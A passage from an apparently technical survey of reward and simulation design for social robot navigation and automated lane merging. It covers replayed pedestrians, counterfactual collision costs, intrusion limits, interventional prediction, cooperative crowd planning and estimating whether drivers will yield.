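*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built this way from walking-tour videos. Software estimated where the ground was walkable and where each pedestrian went. The training set had 6,075 episodes from 33.8 hours of usable video. In each episode, the robot could move freely while the people around it followed their recorded tracks.

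The researchers also trained two robots in the same scenes with simulated people who reacted. For one robot, pedestrians tried to follow their recorded tracks but moved according to the social force model when the robot or another person came near. For the other, a neural network called Trajectron++, trained on the same videos, predicted how each person would respond. The researchers then tested all three robots in 160 scenarios in Arena, a separate simulator whose pedestrians also react according to the social force model.

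| People in training | Reached the goal | Hit a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 81.2% | 13.8% |
| Trajectron++ | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Social force | 58.1% | 39.4% |

The robot that trained with social-force pedestrians did worst in a test with social-force pedestrians. Yao and colleagues' experiment had the same surprising result with a different simulator, robot and crowd. The difference between replay and social force is well outside the margin of error, but the difference between replay and Trajectron++ is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap.

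Wang and colleagues suggest that replay worked better because it preserves the variety of real human movement. That may be right, but replayed people, unlike the others, also never give way to the robot, which could also explain some of the improvement. Yao and colleagues got a similar advantage from artificial pedestrians who ignored the robot. Training a fourth robot in the same video scenes, with rule-driven people who cannot see it, would help show how much of the improvement comes from realism.

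Replay may also make the robot look more self-reliant than it is. The people in the videos could see whoever was holding the camera, and some of them presumably made room. The robot starts within two metres of the camera holder's position and heads for a point near their later route, so it may benefit from that space.

This space was not always enough to avoid a collision in the simulator. A simulated robot that followed the camera holder's own path was counted as hitting a pedestrian in 21 per cent of episodes. The people filming presumably bumped into others less often than that. Some of the counted collisions are probably close passes, because the robot's outline measures 0.7 by 0.5 metres and the software only estimates where people were.

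The researchers also tried two of the learned policies on a four-legged robot, in scripted encounters with people. The replay-trained policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the Trajectron++ policy in 15 of 20, a difference that could well be due to chance with so few trials. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached its goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 0.3 metres of a pedestrian, regardless of whether the robot or the pedestrian kept that distance.

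Replay can also serve as a test. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes tests with replayed pedestrians and with ORCA pedestrians, who react. The tests with replayed pedestrians show whether a robot can reach its goal without making anyone change course. They also reproduce a real hazard, since people may overlook a small robot or notice it too late. If the robot collides with a replayed person, a real person would have had to react to avoid the collision. However, a near miss that would have frightened someone still counts as a success.

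### Mixed crowds and agents that learn together

Real crowds include people who react to a robot and people who don't. Yao and colleagues give the example of pedestrians looking at their phones, who may not notice a robot. A simulator can imitate this mix by giving each person a probability of reacting. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) does this in tests with 20 pedestrians, at high, medium and low levels of responsiveness. At the low level, its robot collided in 6 per cent of 500 runs and needed moderately more time and distance than at the higher levels.

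A small share of inattentive people can be enough to change which behaviour earns the most reward. On the rough figures used earlier, the robot gains one or two points by taking the straighter route and loses about 30 in a collision. If it cannot tell who has noticed it, heading straight at people stops being worthwhile once more than a few per cent of them fail to react. If the designer sets the share too low, the robot still earns more reward by pushing through. Training also has to include enough of these encounters for the robot to learn from them.

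Mixed training also tends to produce a compromise. *Learning When to Adapt* includes a version of Yao and colleagues' method trained across five kinds of crowd. This version took more risks than it should have among non-reactive people, colliding in 7.84 per cent of runs, against 2.80 per cent for the "Cons." version. In reactive crowds it took longer detours than necessary, travelling 13.9 metres on average, while the paper's own method, which estimates how reactive people are, travelled 11.0 metres with a similar success rate.

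Estimating reactivity avoids some of this compromise. The paper's method also did better in the non-reactive crowd, succeeding in 95.5 per cent of runs against 91.9 per cent for the mixed version. But a robot that can identify the people who will move can also choose to head towards them. The shorter route might come from dropping needless detours or from letting pedestrians do more of the avoiding, and path length alone does not show which.

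The remaining option is to let the other agents learn too, as in the self-play used for cars. An agent that loses reward when it is delayed has a reason not to give way, so pushing in does not always work. This is more demanding than a crowd that always gives way. But in the usual form of self-play, only the agent that waits loses reward for the delay, not the one that pushed in. The agents can also settle on conventions that people don't share, as Sisask and colleagues' cars did at the stop line.

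If a designer's main worry is that a robot will learn to push through crowds, the evidence favours training it mostly with people who ignore it, whether artificial or replayed. That evidence is about collisions and successful arrivals. To find out how much the robot burdens other people, the designer also has to run it among people who can react and record what they do.

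## Charging for collisions that would have happened had nobody reacted

Hiding the robot from the simulated people discourages it from creating conflicts, but then they never respond to it. A designer can instead let the simulated people react and work out, for each encounter, whether the robot would have hit them if they had kept going. Training penalizes the robot for that hypothetical collision even if someone prevented it by stepping aside.

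A counterfactual collision cost charges the agent for collisions that would have happened had nobody reacted. Unlike an ordinary collision cost, it depends only on q, how often the agent creates conflicts, not on f, how often people fail to resolve them, so having alert people nearby doesn't lower it.

### Computing the hypothetical collision

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Freeze the scene when the agent makes its move, and note where everyone is and how fast they are going.
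2. Roll the other person forward from that moment as if the agent were not there.
3. Roll the agent forward along the path it really took.
4. Check at each time step whether the two bodies overlap.
5. If they do, charge the agent.

In symbols, for a move at time t,

h(t) = 1 if | a(t + k) − p(t + k) | < R for some k from 1 to K, and 0 otherwise

where a is the agent's real position, p the position the person would have reached without the agent, R the distance between their centres at which they touch, and K the number of time steps the check covers. The designer can subtract a multiple of h from the reward or put a limit on its expected total.

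It is hard to estimate p because nobody observes it. The simplest option is to assume that the person keeps their current speed and heading. Some driving researchers already do something close to this. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, lists collision penalties among the most common rewards and notes that some studies also penalise a short time to collision, meaning the time until two vehicles touch if neither changes velocity.

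A trained predictor that forecasts a person's path from their past movements and those of people nearby can do better than a straight line, as long as the agent is not among its inputs. The designer can also use a recording of the person made without the agent. In a simulator, that means rerunning the scene without the agent, using the same goals and random numbers. This is the most faithful option because the simulated person still turns corners and avoids other people, but it requires an extra simulation and is not available on a real street.

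### A penalty for standing in someone's predicted path

Liu and colleagues included a penalty of this kind in the reward for their 2022 crowd-navigation robot. At each time step, a predictor forecasts everyone's next five positions. If the robot overlaps the position forecast for a person k steps ahead, it loses 20 / 2ᵏ points, which is 10 points for one step ahead, 5 for two and 0.625 for five. It loses 20 points for a real collision. Only the largest penalty applies at each step, so getting in the way of three people is penalized no more than getting in the way of the one it would hit soonest.

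The penalty depends only on the current state, which includes predicted positions for people but only the current position of the robot. It therefore compares where the robot is now with where people are predicted to be within the next 1.25 seconds, assuming quarter-second steps as in CrowdNav. A robot that darts across in front of someone may be penalized even though it will be gone when they arrive, while a robot heading straight at someone isn't penalized until that person is predicted to reach the robot's current position within that time.

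If the robot stands still in front of someone who keeps walking, it loses 0.625, 1.25, 2.5, 5 and then 10 points over five steps. That adds up to 19.4 points before the collision itself, so the forecasts roughly double the total penalty, and the robot starts losing points up to a second before the collision.

Liu and colleagues compared four versions of the robot over 500 test cases each, in a crowd whose members varied in size and speed and sometimes changed goals. In the table, intrusion time is the share of time steps in which the robot overlapped a position that someone actually occupied within the next five steps.

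| Forecast used | Reached the goal | Travel time | Intrusion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no penalty | 67% | 16.8 s | 16.1% |
| Constant velocity | 87% | 14.0 s | 7.0% |
| Trained predictor | 89% | 15.0 s | 4.2% |
| People's true future paths | 90% | 16.0 s | 1.7% |

The constant-velocity forecast gave most of the improvement in success rate. Liu and colleagues explain that ORCA pedestrians tend to walk in straight lines when nobody is near, so a straight-line forecast is often right. In a second crowd, without the first crowd's variation in size, speed and goals, the success rate was 94 per cent with each of the three forecasts and 82 per cent without a forecast.

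The robots with forecasts also received them as inputs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of better information. The more important limitation here is that the simulated people never reacted to the robot, so every hypothetical collision would have become real unless the robot moved. The penalty gave the robot earlier and more frequent feedback, but these results do not show whether it would stop a robot from pushing through people who do react.

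Liu and colleagues also ran the policy on a real robot among one to four people. The robot reached its goal in 15 of 18 trials, though the people may have made room for it, and hit a wall in the other three.

### A limit on intrusions

Yao and colleagues use similar forecasts in their limit on intrusions. Each person has a zone around their current position that reaches 0.25 metres beyond the point of contact, and further zones around their next two predicted positions. The cost at each time step is 2.5 times the robot's deepest intrusion into any zone, in metres. The total cost per run is limited to an average of 0.4, which allows 0.16 metres of intrusion, such as one time step at 16 centimetres or four at 4 centimetres.

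The zones around predicted positions are wider when the predictor has recently been wrong. At every step, the system compares where a person is with where it had predicted they would be. The margin grows if the error was larger than the current margin, and otherwise shrinks by a ninth of that amount. It therefore settles at a width that covers about nine errors in ten. This method is called adaptive conformal inference. Yao and colleagues found that the margins covered between 90.2 and 92.3 per cent of the errors, depending on how far ahead the forecast went.

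A robot trained with the same forecasts and margins but no limit on intrusions collided in 5.92 per cent of runs, against 2.93 per cent with the limit. Its intrusion time was 8.8 per cent, against 2.7 per cent, and it arrived about four seconds sooner. So the limit itself, and not just the extra information, changed the robot's behaviour.

Yao and colleagues then varied the limit, training one policy at each value and testing it in 1,250 runs.

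| Limit on intrusion cost | Collisions | Travel time | Intrusion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.80% | 18.5 s | 2.73% |
| 0.6 | 3.04% | 16.2 s | 3.59% |
| 0.8 | 5.44% | 13.6 s | 5.61% |
| 1.0 | 5.68% | 13.5 s | 6.62% |
| 1.2 | 6.24% | 13.0 s | 7.31% |

They recommend the lowest limit at which training still converges. Raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.6 saves more than two seconds and adds only three collisions to the original 35, so 0.6 looks like a reasonable alternative. Raising it to 0.8 saves about as much time again, but collisions rise from 38 to 68. There is only one policy at each limit, so some of that increase may be luck.

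The people in the sweep ignored the robot, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. Robots trained in a reactive crowd still depended on people's reactions under the same kind of limit, probably in part because the forecast was short. It covered two quarter-second steps, or half a second, whereas ORCA pedestrians start correcting their course some seconds before a collision.

### The forced merge again

The earlier motorway example shows the effect this charge can have with a longer forecast. In that example, a car lost 8 points if it waited to merge, but none if it cut in 18 metres ahead of a driver who always braked.

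If the driver continues at a constant 28 metres per second behind a car doing 20, the cars collide after 2.25 seconds, so h = 1. A real crash loses 1,000 points. If the hypothetical crash has weight w relative to a real one, forcing the merge loses 1,000w points, and the car waits whenever w is above 0.008. If drivers fail to brake 0.4 per cent of the time, forcing the merge already loses 4 points on average from real crashes, so a weight above 0.004 is enough to make the car wait.

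Limiting the number of crashes that would have happened had nobody reacted also works. If the designer allows one such crash per 1,000 merges, the car can force only one merge in 1,000, however alert the other drivers are.

But suppose the gap is 72 metres and the speeds are the same. If nobody reacts, the cars touch after 9 seconds. A driver who takes one second to react has 64 metres left and needs to slow down at only 0.5 m/s², which may well take no more than easing off the accelerator. Few people would call that a forced merge. Yet if the check covers ten seconds, h is 1 for both gaps, so the car loses the same 50 points for merging 72 metres ahead as for cutting in 18 metres ahead, and it will turn down both gaps.

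With a five-second check, only the 18-metre merge incurs the charge. With a two-second check, neither does at the moment the car enters the lane. The choice of horizon is therefore also a choice about how much braking to overlook. If the gap would close in T seconds and the driver reacts after τ seconds, then

braking needed = closing speed / (2 × (T − τ))

With a five-second horizon and a one-second reaction time, the car can make another driver brake at up to 1 m/s² without a penalty when the gap closes at 8 metres per second. At 16 metres per second, the limit rises to 2 m/s². No single horizon corresponds to the same amount of braking at every speed.

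Reducing the charge for later collisions helps. Liu and colleagues halve it with each step, but their quarter-second steps are too short for a motorway. Suppose instead that the charge halves with every second until contact. With w = 0.1, it is then 21 points for the 18-metre merge and 0.2 points for the 72-metre merge, so the car waits in the first case and goes in the second, which seems right. But the charge still depends on the time until contact rather than the effort needed to avoid it, so a designer who cares about the braking would do better to charge for it directly.

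The charge can also be too high when both sides help avoid a collision. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian each move 30 centimetres to the side and pass comfortably. If the pedestrian had not moved, they would have collided, so the robot is charged as much as if it had made no effort. A heavy charge therefore teaches the robot to do all of the avoiding, and where that is impossible, the robot might not move at all.

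### When the person has already begun to yield

Both crowd robots restart the forecast at every time step from the person's current position. This is harmless when people ignore the robot, but when they react to it, the penalty leaves out much of the yielding it should include.

Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second and a pedestrian is walking straight towards it at 1.3 metres per second. The pedestrian starts to veer off when they are 4 metres apart. Until then, the robot receives no penalty under Liu and colleagues' rule, because the forecast reaches only about 1.6 metres in front of the pedestrian. After that, the forecast follows the pedestrian's new heading and passes clear of the robot, so the robot is never penalised, even though the pedestrian did all of the avoiding.

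The same thing happens on the motorway, a little more slowly. Suppose the driver in the 18-metre example reacts after one second and brakes at 6.4 m/s², enough to leave a five-metre gap. A constant-velocity forecast with a three-second horizon still predicts a crash for about the first second of braking. A forecast that assumes the braking will continue predicts no crash from the moment braking begins.

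The agent is penalized less the earlier someone gets out of the way, which creates a bad incentive. A robot that alarms people from a distance can end up with a smaller penalty than one that people barely notice.

One remedy is to compare the robot's position with where a forecast from a few seconds ago placed the person at this moment, rather than with where the person is now heading. In the example, a forecast from before the pedestrian veered puts them exactly where the robot is about to walk, so the robot is penalized. Yao and colleagues' system already keeps its forecasts for up to five steps to measure its errors, so the extra work would be small, but the forecasts would have to go back further, to a time before the person reacted.

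Old forecasts also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the robot. In Yao and colleagues' simulator, each pedestrian may have a 50% chance of picking a new goal every five steps. If someone heads for a new goal and the robot moves through the space they left, the robot has not pushed anyone aside, but a penalty based on an old forecast would still penalize it for a collision. Rerunning the simulation with the same goal changes and no robot avoids this mistake.

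Recorded traffic can't be rerun to see what would have happened had nobody reacted, but a comparison used in *RCG* (2025), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, would help. *RCG* scores each road user's recorded path using measures such as time to collision, then scores an imagined path on which that road user continues in lane at constant speed. If the recorded path is clearly safer, the road user is labelled "safe". A driver who braked for a merging car should get that label, which would be evidence of who avoided the collision. The labels are only relative, because the researchers set the threshold so that "safe", "neutral" and "unsafe" would be about equally common.

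### Predictors that already expect people to yield

A predictor can hide yielding even when the forecast starts early enough. Planners for automated cars often use a model that forecasts what another driver will do if the car takes a given path, a task that *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) calls conditional behaviour prediction. If a designer reuses such a model for the counterfactual check and gives it the agent's forced merge as input, it forecasts that the driver behind will brake. The forecast then contains no overlap, so the agent is not charged.

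These models can also exaggerate how readily people yield. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) demonstrates this with a small simulation. A human-driven car and a robot car approach a point where their paths cross. Both start 15 metres away, the human at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5. The car that would arrive sooner at its current speed has priority, so the human has priority at first. The robot then accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 metres per second.

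The forecast conditioned on that plan was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. But when Tang and colleagues had the robot carry out the plan in 10,000 simulated trials, the human sometimes did not yield, and braked much later than forecast when they did. This is because, ignoring the simulation's random variation, the robot gains priority only after 0.75 seconds. By then the human is 9 metres from the crossing point and needs to brake at about 3.6 m/s².

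The forecast goes wrong because the model learned from normal driving, where the robot speeds through mainly when the human has already slowed down. In that setting, the robot's speeding is good evidence that the human is yielding. But a robot that speeds up regardless of what the human is doing can't cause the human to have slowed down beforehand. Tang and colleagues compare the conditional forecast to a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance.

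They argue that planners need an interventional prediction, which is a forecast of what people do when the planner imposes a path on the car. The imposed path gives no evidence of what the other driver was already doing, and people can respond to each part of it only after it has happened.

Tang and colleagues applied this test to a real predictor, Trajectron++, using the nuScenes dataset of recorded drives. They split the car's next six seconds of movement into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of other road users over the first two seconds. They used the Shapley value, which averages the benefit of adding one input over every combination of the others. The last four seconds should have contributed nothing, since nobody could have reacted to them yet, but each of the two later parts contributed about a third as much as the first, measured by average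 position error. When the researchers blocked the channel through which the later movements reached the early forecasts, this contribution fell to zero.

The flawed model can do better on ordinary accuracy scores. Supplying the car's future motion improved one standard score by 13.4 per cent in the original Trajectron++ and by 4.8 per cent in the corrected version, while position errors were about the same for both. In recorded drives the car responded to the people around it, so its future motion helps predict theirs. This information misleads only when a planner tries something the recorded driver would not have done. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) warns more generally that feeding an action into a predictive model does not by itself show how others would respond to an action nobody took.

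An interventional predictor is suited to estimating the risk of a real collision because it includes any yielding that would happen. A counterfactual check needs a different predictor, one that forecasts the person's path without the agent. Using both is helpful because the difference between their forecasts is the change the agent causes.

Leaving the agent out of the inputs may still not be enough. If a predictor trains on recordings made from a moving car, in which most pedestrians near the kerb stopped because the car was coming, it may forecast that pedestrians will stop at kerbs even where nobody would have stopped without a car. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by training their predictor on simulated people who never reacted to the robot. Real traffic doesn't provide such data. A constant-velocity forecast is crude, but it avoids the problem because it isn't trained on recordings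 of people giving way.

### Getting in the way without a collision course

This penalty misses burdens that involve no hypothetical collision. If a robot stops in a doorway and someone walks up and waits, the robot is penalized only while the person is approaching. Once the person stands still, a constant-velocity forecast predicts that they will stay still, so the robot can block the door for another minute without penalty. Similarly, a car that stays alongside a driver who wants to take an exit is on a parallel course, so it isn't penalized when the driver misses the exit.

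Rerunning the scene without the agent catches both cases, because the person then goes through the door and the driver turns across the space where the car was. This works only if the simulation includes where people want to go, as most crowd simulators do by giving each person a goal.

The constant-velocity check also misses close cut-ins at the same speed. If the automated car enters five metres in front of the driver and both travel at 28 metres per second, the forecast shows no collision. But the driver is less than a fifth of a second behind and will want to drop back. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) indicates how much such a check can miss. In 51.2 per cent of the car-following moments it analyses, the car behind was no faster than the car in front, so the time to collision was infinite. Yet in 7.6 per cent of those moments, the cars would have collided if the one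 in front had braked and the one behind had kept accelerating as before until its driver could react. The counterfactual check would register some of these cases if it included a sudden stop by the agent.

People also change course to avoid near misses. *Minimal predicted distance* reports an experiment in which 30 people walked in pairs on potentially colliding paths. Walkers changed their movement only when they would otherwise have passed within a metre of each other. A robot on course to miss someone by half a metre would probably make them adjust too, but a check for overlap would not penalize it. The designer could penalize any predicted pass closer than a metre, though people may want more or less room from a robot than from each other.

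### How much misbehaviour a car can tolerate

Assuming that other drivers never react is extreme. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, vary how badly other drivers behave. They take an ordinary drive and simulate it repeatedly, making the other drivers misbehave slightly more each time. The counterfactual safety margin is the smallest amount of misbehaviour that raises the probability of a collision above a small threshold. A car with a small margin depends heavily on other people driving well.

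This distinguishes the two merges that the long-horizon check treated alike. Suppose the misbehaviour is a slow reaction and the driver behind can, as before, brake at up to 8 m/s², which uses 4 metres of the gap. To avoid a crash, the driver must react within 1.75 seconds if the gap is 18 metres, or within 8.5 seconds if it is 72 metres.

Zanardi and colleagues simulate five kinds of misbehaviour by other drivers: driving more aggressively, looking away for longer, reacting later, ignoring stop signs and red lights more often, and failing to notice the car until it is closer. A driver who never notices the car is like a pedestrian who cannot see the robot.

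The researchers tested the method on simulated drives from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios. Collisions became more likely as misbehaviour increased, on average though not in every drive. Cars given a 0.2-second delay or a view of only 10 metres generally had smaller margins than the normal version. Margins did not differ markedly between fast and slow traffic, but the simulated crashes in fast traffic caused more serious injuries. A designer who uses the margin as a cost would therefore also want to account for severity.

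The method also requires knowing what the agent would have done, but someone outside the company that built a car usually cannot rerun its software to find out. Zanardi and colleagues therefore propose two bounds on the margin. The lower bound assumes that the car repeats its recorded path whatever the others do, and the upper bound assumes that it makes the best possible evasive manoeuvre.

The counterfactual collision cost rolls the agent forward on its real path, which pessimistically assumes that the agent would not have reacted either. This unfairly penalizes a car that edges forward to see whether someone will let it in and would have stopped if no one had. A developer, who has the policy, can run it against a driver who does not react and check whether the car backs off. But a car that drives at people and swerves only at the last moment would also pass this test, so a developer who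 uses it needs another penalty for bluffing.

To turn a margin into a risk, the designer needs to know how common each kind of misbehaviour is. If 2 per cent of drivers take longer than 1.75 seconds to react, then f for the 18-metre merge is 2 per cent. Zanardi and colleagues suggest estimating such figures from insurance claims and from the misbehaviour that automated cars record on the road. Until those figures exist, designers can use margins to rank cars and identify risky situations, but not to calculate a crash rate.

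Simulating every kind of misbehaviour by every road user takes a lot of computation, but *CounterScene* (2026) suggests a way to narrow the search. It ranks other road users by how much danger their current safe behaviour is preventing, using measures such as closing speed and minimum distance, and then changes the behaviour of the highest-ranked one. In the 18-metre merge, that would be the driver behind.

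## Deciding how much cooperation to count on

A counterfactual collision cost penalises an agent for relying on others to react. In a sparse crowd, a robot can usually avoid the penalty by going round people. In a packed crowd there may be no way round, and a robot that doesn't count on people to make room will then stay where it is.

### Why better prediction does not unfreeze a robot

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) argues that the accuracy of forecasts has little to do with freezing. The more obvious explanation is that planners freeze because they are unsure where people are going, in which case better forecasts would fix the problem. If a planner extrapolates each person's current velocity, the area where that person might be grows with every second it looks ahead, and the areas for several people soon cover the room.

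Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better forecasts alone can't get a robot through a dense enough crowd. Even if the planner knew exactly where everyone would walk, their paths would be fixed, and the robot would have to find a route through whatever floor was left. Each extra person takes up more of that floor, so the best route gets longer or riskier until no acceptable route remains. Real forecasts are less certain, so they leave the robot even less room.

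Trautman illustrates this with people walking shoulder to shoulder. They would part for the robot, but a planner that predicts an unbroken row sends the robot around them. That prediction is perfect only for a crowd without a robot, because it leaves out the robot's effect on people.

The argument does not establish the density at which freezing starts, and better forecasts do help below that density. *DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020) trained a robot to move through crowds with and without forecasts of pedestrians' next positions. At 1 to 1.5 metres from an obstacle, the robot froze in 33 per cent of tests without the forecasts and 5 per cent with them. Within a metre, both versions froze in every test.

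Low crowd density also helps explain why robots trained among people who ignored them did well in Yao and colleagues' simulator. Twenty people in a square 12 metres on a side is 0.14 people per square metre, which leaves plenty of room for a detour. Trautman worked in crowds up to seven times as dense.

### Planning for everyone at once

One way to include the robot's effect on people is for the planner to assume that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot chooses. Trautman rejects this because it assumes that the robot can fully control the crowd, which would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

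His own planner treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and scores everyone's paths together. The score multiplies the probability of each path on its own by a factor for every pair at every moment,

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two people would be in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.87 at 2h. The planner looks for the set of paths with the highest score, moves the robot one step along its own path and repeats this about ten times a second. If someone keeps coming without making room, the new observations gradually outweigh the assumption that they will, and the robot goes round them.

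The split of the avoiding depends on how flexible each path is in the model, so it can be uneven. In a simplified case, a robot and a pedestrian meet head on and need to end up 60 centimetres apart sideways. The model gives the robot's path a typical sideways spread of 10 centimetres and the pedestrian's a spread of 30. Each one's share of the avoiding is proportional to the square of its spread, so in the most probable outcome the robot moves 6 centimetres and the pedestrian moves 54. A planner of this kind can therefore assign more of the avoiding to someone simply because its prediction of their path is less certain.

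### A trial in a university cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and two colleagues tested the idea at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, and *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013) reports 488 runs over about three months. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second had to cross six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Signs at the doors warned people about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, but the planners received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

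A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of a person or a wall, neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision, and the operator pressed the emergency stop. The non-cooperative planner forecast each person's path separately, allowing for several possible destinations. One cooperative planner used the same forecasts, and the other used simpler ones with a single destination.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
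|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, simpler forecasts | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, same forecasts | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The cooperative planners generally ran in thinner crowds, so the last column estimates their results in the mix of crowds that the non-cooperative planner faced, using their rate of unsafe runs at each density. With this adjustment, the better cooperative planner cuts unsafe runs by half rather than by more than two-thirds. The estimate is rough because that planner had only five runs in the two densest groups, all of them unsafe. But even the cooperative planner with simpler forecasts did better than the non-cooperative one, which supports the claim that forecasts matter less than cooperation.

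The non-cooperative robot usually crept along the walls to keep away from people, rather than standing still. It could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls, so they were involved in many of its unsafe runs. This behaviour still fits Trautman and Krause's account of freezing, which includes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres.

A fourth planner did freeze. It drove straight ahead at the highest speed it calculated to be safe and stopped if there was none. It had no unsafe runs in 80, so it was the best of the automated planners by collision count. But above 0.55 people per square metre, it hardly moved until the crowd thinned.

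One weakness of the trial is that Trautman himself was the operator who judged when to stop the robot. He also walked within a few metres of it, which may have affected how people behaved. More importantly here, Trautman and colleagues did not measure how far people moved or how long they waited, so the trial shows that counting on cooperation got the robot across more safely, but not how much this inconvenienced the people having lunch.

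### What merging cars gain

The same problem arises when a car merges into a slow queue. In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, each simulated driver has a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. The driver gives way if the merging car will reach the merge point in less than c times the driver's own arrival time. A driver four seconds away with a c of 0.5 gives way only to a car that will arrive in less than two seconds. A driver with a c of 0 ignores the car until it crosses the merge point.

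The researchers tested several planners and learned policies in 1,000 dense merges each, with a time limit of 50 seconds. One planner, which simulated possible futures, was the fastest but had many collisions when it assumed that every driver would cooperate fully. When it assumed that nobody would cooperate, it was the slowest and ran out of time most often, yet it still collided in far more than 1 per cent of runs. One possible reason is that drivers who unexpectedly gave way were still in a space that the planner had predicted they would leave.

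The learned policies ran out of time much less often than any of the planners. A policy that received only positions and speeds collided in 2 per cent of runs. When it also received an estimate of each driver's cooperativeness, collisions fell to about 0.6 per cent, roughly the same as with the true value.

Learned policies can freeze too. One that was trained in dense traffic from the start learned to sit in the merge lane forever. The reward helps explain why. The policy earned 1 for reaching a point 50 metres past the merge and −1 for a collision, and later rewards were discounted by 5 per cent every half-second. At 5 metres per second, the goal is ten seconds past the merge point, so at the moment of merging it is worth only 0.36. Attempting the merge beats standing still only if fewer than about 26 per cent of attempts end in a collision, and a policy early in training collides more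 often than that. Starting the training in lighter traffic solved the problem.

Saxena and colleagues compared their learning car with planners that assumed other cars would keep their current speed. The table gives success rates when half of the traffic randomly stopped and started.

| Method | Cooperative drivers | Aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Best planner assuming constant speed | 26% | 21% |
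| Planner with a neural network forecasting neighbours' movements | 99% | 81% |
| Learning car | 85.5% | 80% |

The constant-speed planners collided when they checked too little of their planned path for conflicts, and froze when they checked too much. The planner with the neural network did best, but it only had to enter the lane, while the learning car had to stay there for five seconds. The planner also took 24 to 29 seconds to merge, compared with 16 to 18 for the learning car. Its success rate fell by 18 percentage points among aggressive drivers, which suggests that it depended more on other drivers letting it in.

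These success rates count several kinds of failure together, including collisions, running out of road and running out of time. They show that accounting for other drivers' reactions gets more cars into the lane, but not how much of the gain came from fewer collisions and how much from less freezing.

### Estimating whether a driver will yield

Since neither extreme assumption works well, the agent needs an estimate for each driver. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* uses a Bayesian filter, which starts with a probability θ that the driver is cooperative and updates it every half-second:

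new θ = L₁θ / ( L₁θ + L₀(1 − θ) )

L₁ is the likelihood of the driver's latest movement if they are cooperative, and L₀ is its likelihood if they are not. The filter treats every driver as either cooperative or uncooperative, although the simulated drivers cooperate to varying degrees.

Suppose θ starts at 0.5 and the driver is travelling at 5 metres per second. The model predicts that a cooperative driver will slow to 4 metres per second in the next half-second and that an uncooperative one will not slow. The filter allows for errors of about a metre in position and a metre per second in speed, so θ rises to 0.63 if the driver does slow to 4. After two more half-seconds of similar braking, it reaches 0.83. The driver must therefore have been yielding for a second and a half before the agent is fairly confident that the driver will yield.

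The filter also can't distinguish the two kinds of driver when both would do the same thing. A cooperative driver reacts only when the merging car is likely to arrive first, so a merging car that hangs back gets no evidence about which drivers would have let it in.

Li and colleagues use a classifier trained on recorded merges instead. It calculates

P(yield) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of the distance between the two cars, the speeds of both cars and of the one in front, the gap in the target lane, and how far the merging car still is from the centre of that lane. Training chooses the weights that best separate the drivers who yielded from those who did not. The 0.85 threshold above which the planner treats yielding as certain corresponds to a z of about 1.73.

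A classifier like this can make an estimate before the driver starts to brake. But its inputs include the merging car's position and speed, so it is open to the error Tang and colleagues demonstrated, in which the estimate rises simply because the merging car moves over, whether or not the driver has noticed it.

### Will they yield, can the agent stop, and should they have to?

A high probability that a driver will yield is not enough reason for an agent to go, though it is often treated as one. The agent also has to consider whether it could still avoid a collision if the driver did not yield, which depends on speed and distance, and whether the driver should have to yield, which depends on who has right of way and how much of a burden yielding would be.

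In the cafeteria, a wrong guess about a person did little harm, because the robot could stop from its full speed of 0.3 metres per second in about half a second and less than 15 centimetres. A car that has just cut in 18 metres ahead of a faster driver on a motorway may have a much better estimate of what that driver will do, but no way to avoid a collision if the estimate is wrong. Even if a robot knows that a man with a walking frame will stop for it, and could itself stop for him, that is no reason for him to be the one who waits.

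How sure the agent must be that people will cooperate depends on whether it can back out if they don't. In the earlier motorway example, waiting lost 8 points and a collision 1,000, so the car needed to be more than 99.2 per cent sure that the driver would brake. Suppose instead that the car can try for the gap and withdraw if the driver does not yield, losing 2 points on top of the 8 for waiting. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of yielding is above 20 per cent. This calculation leaves out the burden on the driver, so it cannot show that the attempt is fair.

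### Probing before committing

An agent probes when it moves just far enough to get a reaction from a person and can still stop or withdraw if none comes. It has committed once only that person can prevent a collision.

Take a car approaching a merge point at speed v, which can brake at 4 m/s² and makes a new decision every half-second. To stop, it needs

v / 2 + v² / 8

metres, or 5.6 metres at 5 metres per second, 1.5 metres at 2 and 0.6 metres at 1. Suppose a fully cooperative driver in the main lane is 12 metres from the merge point at 5 metres per second, and so 2.4 seconds away.

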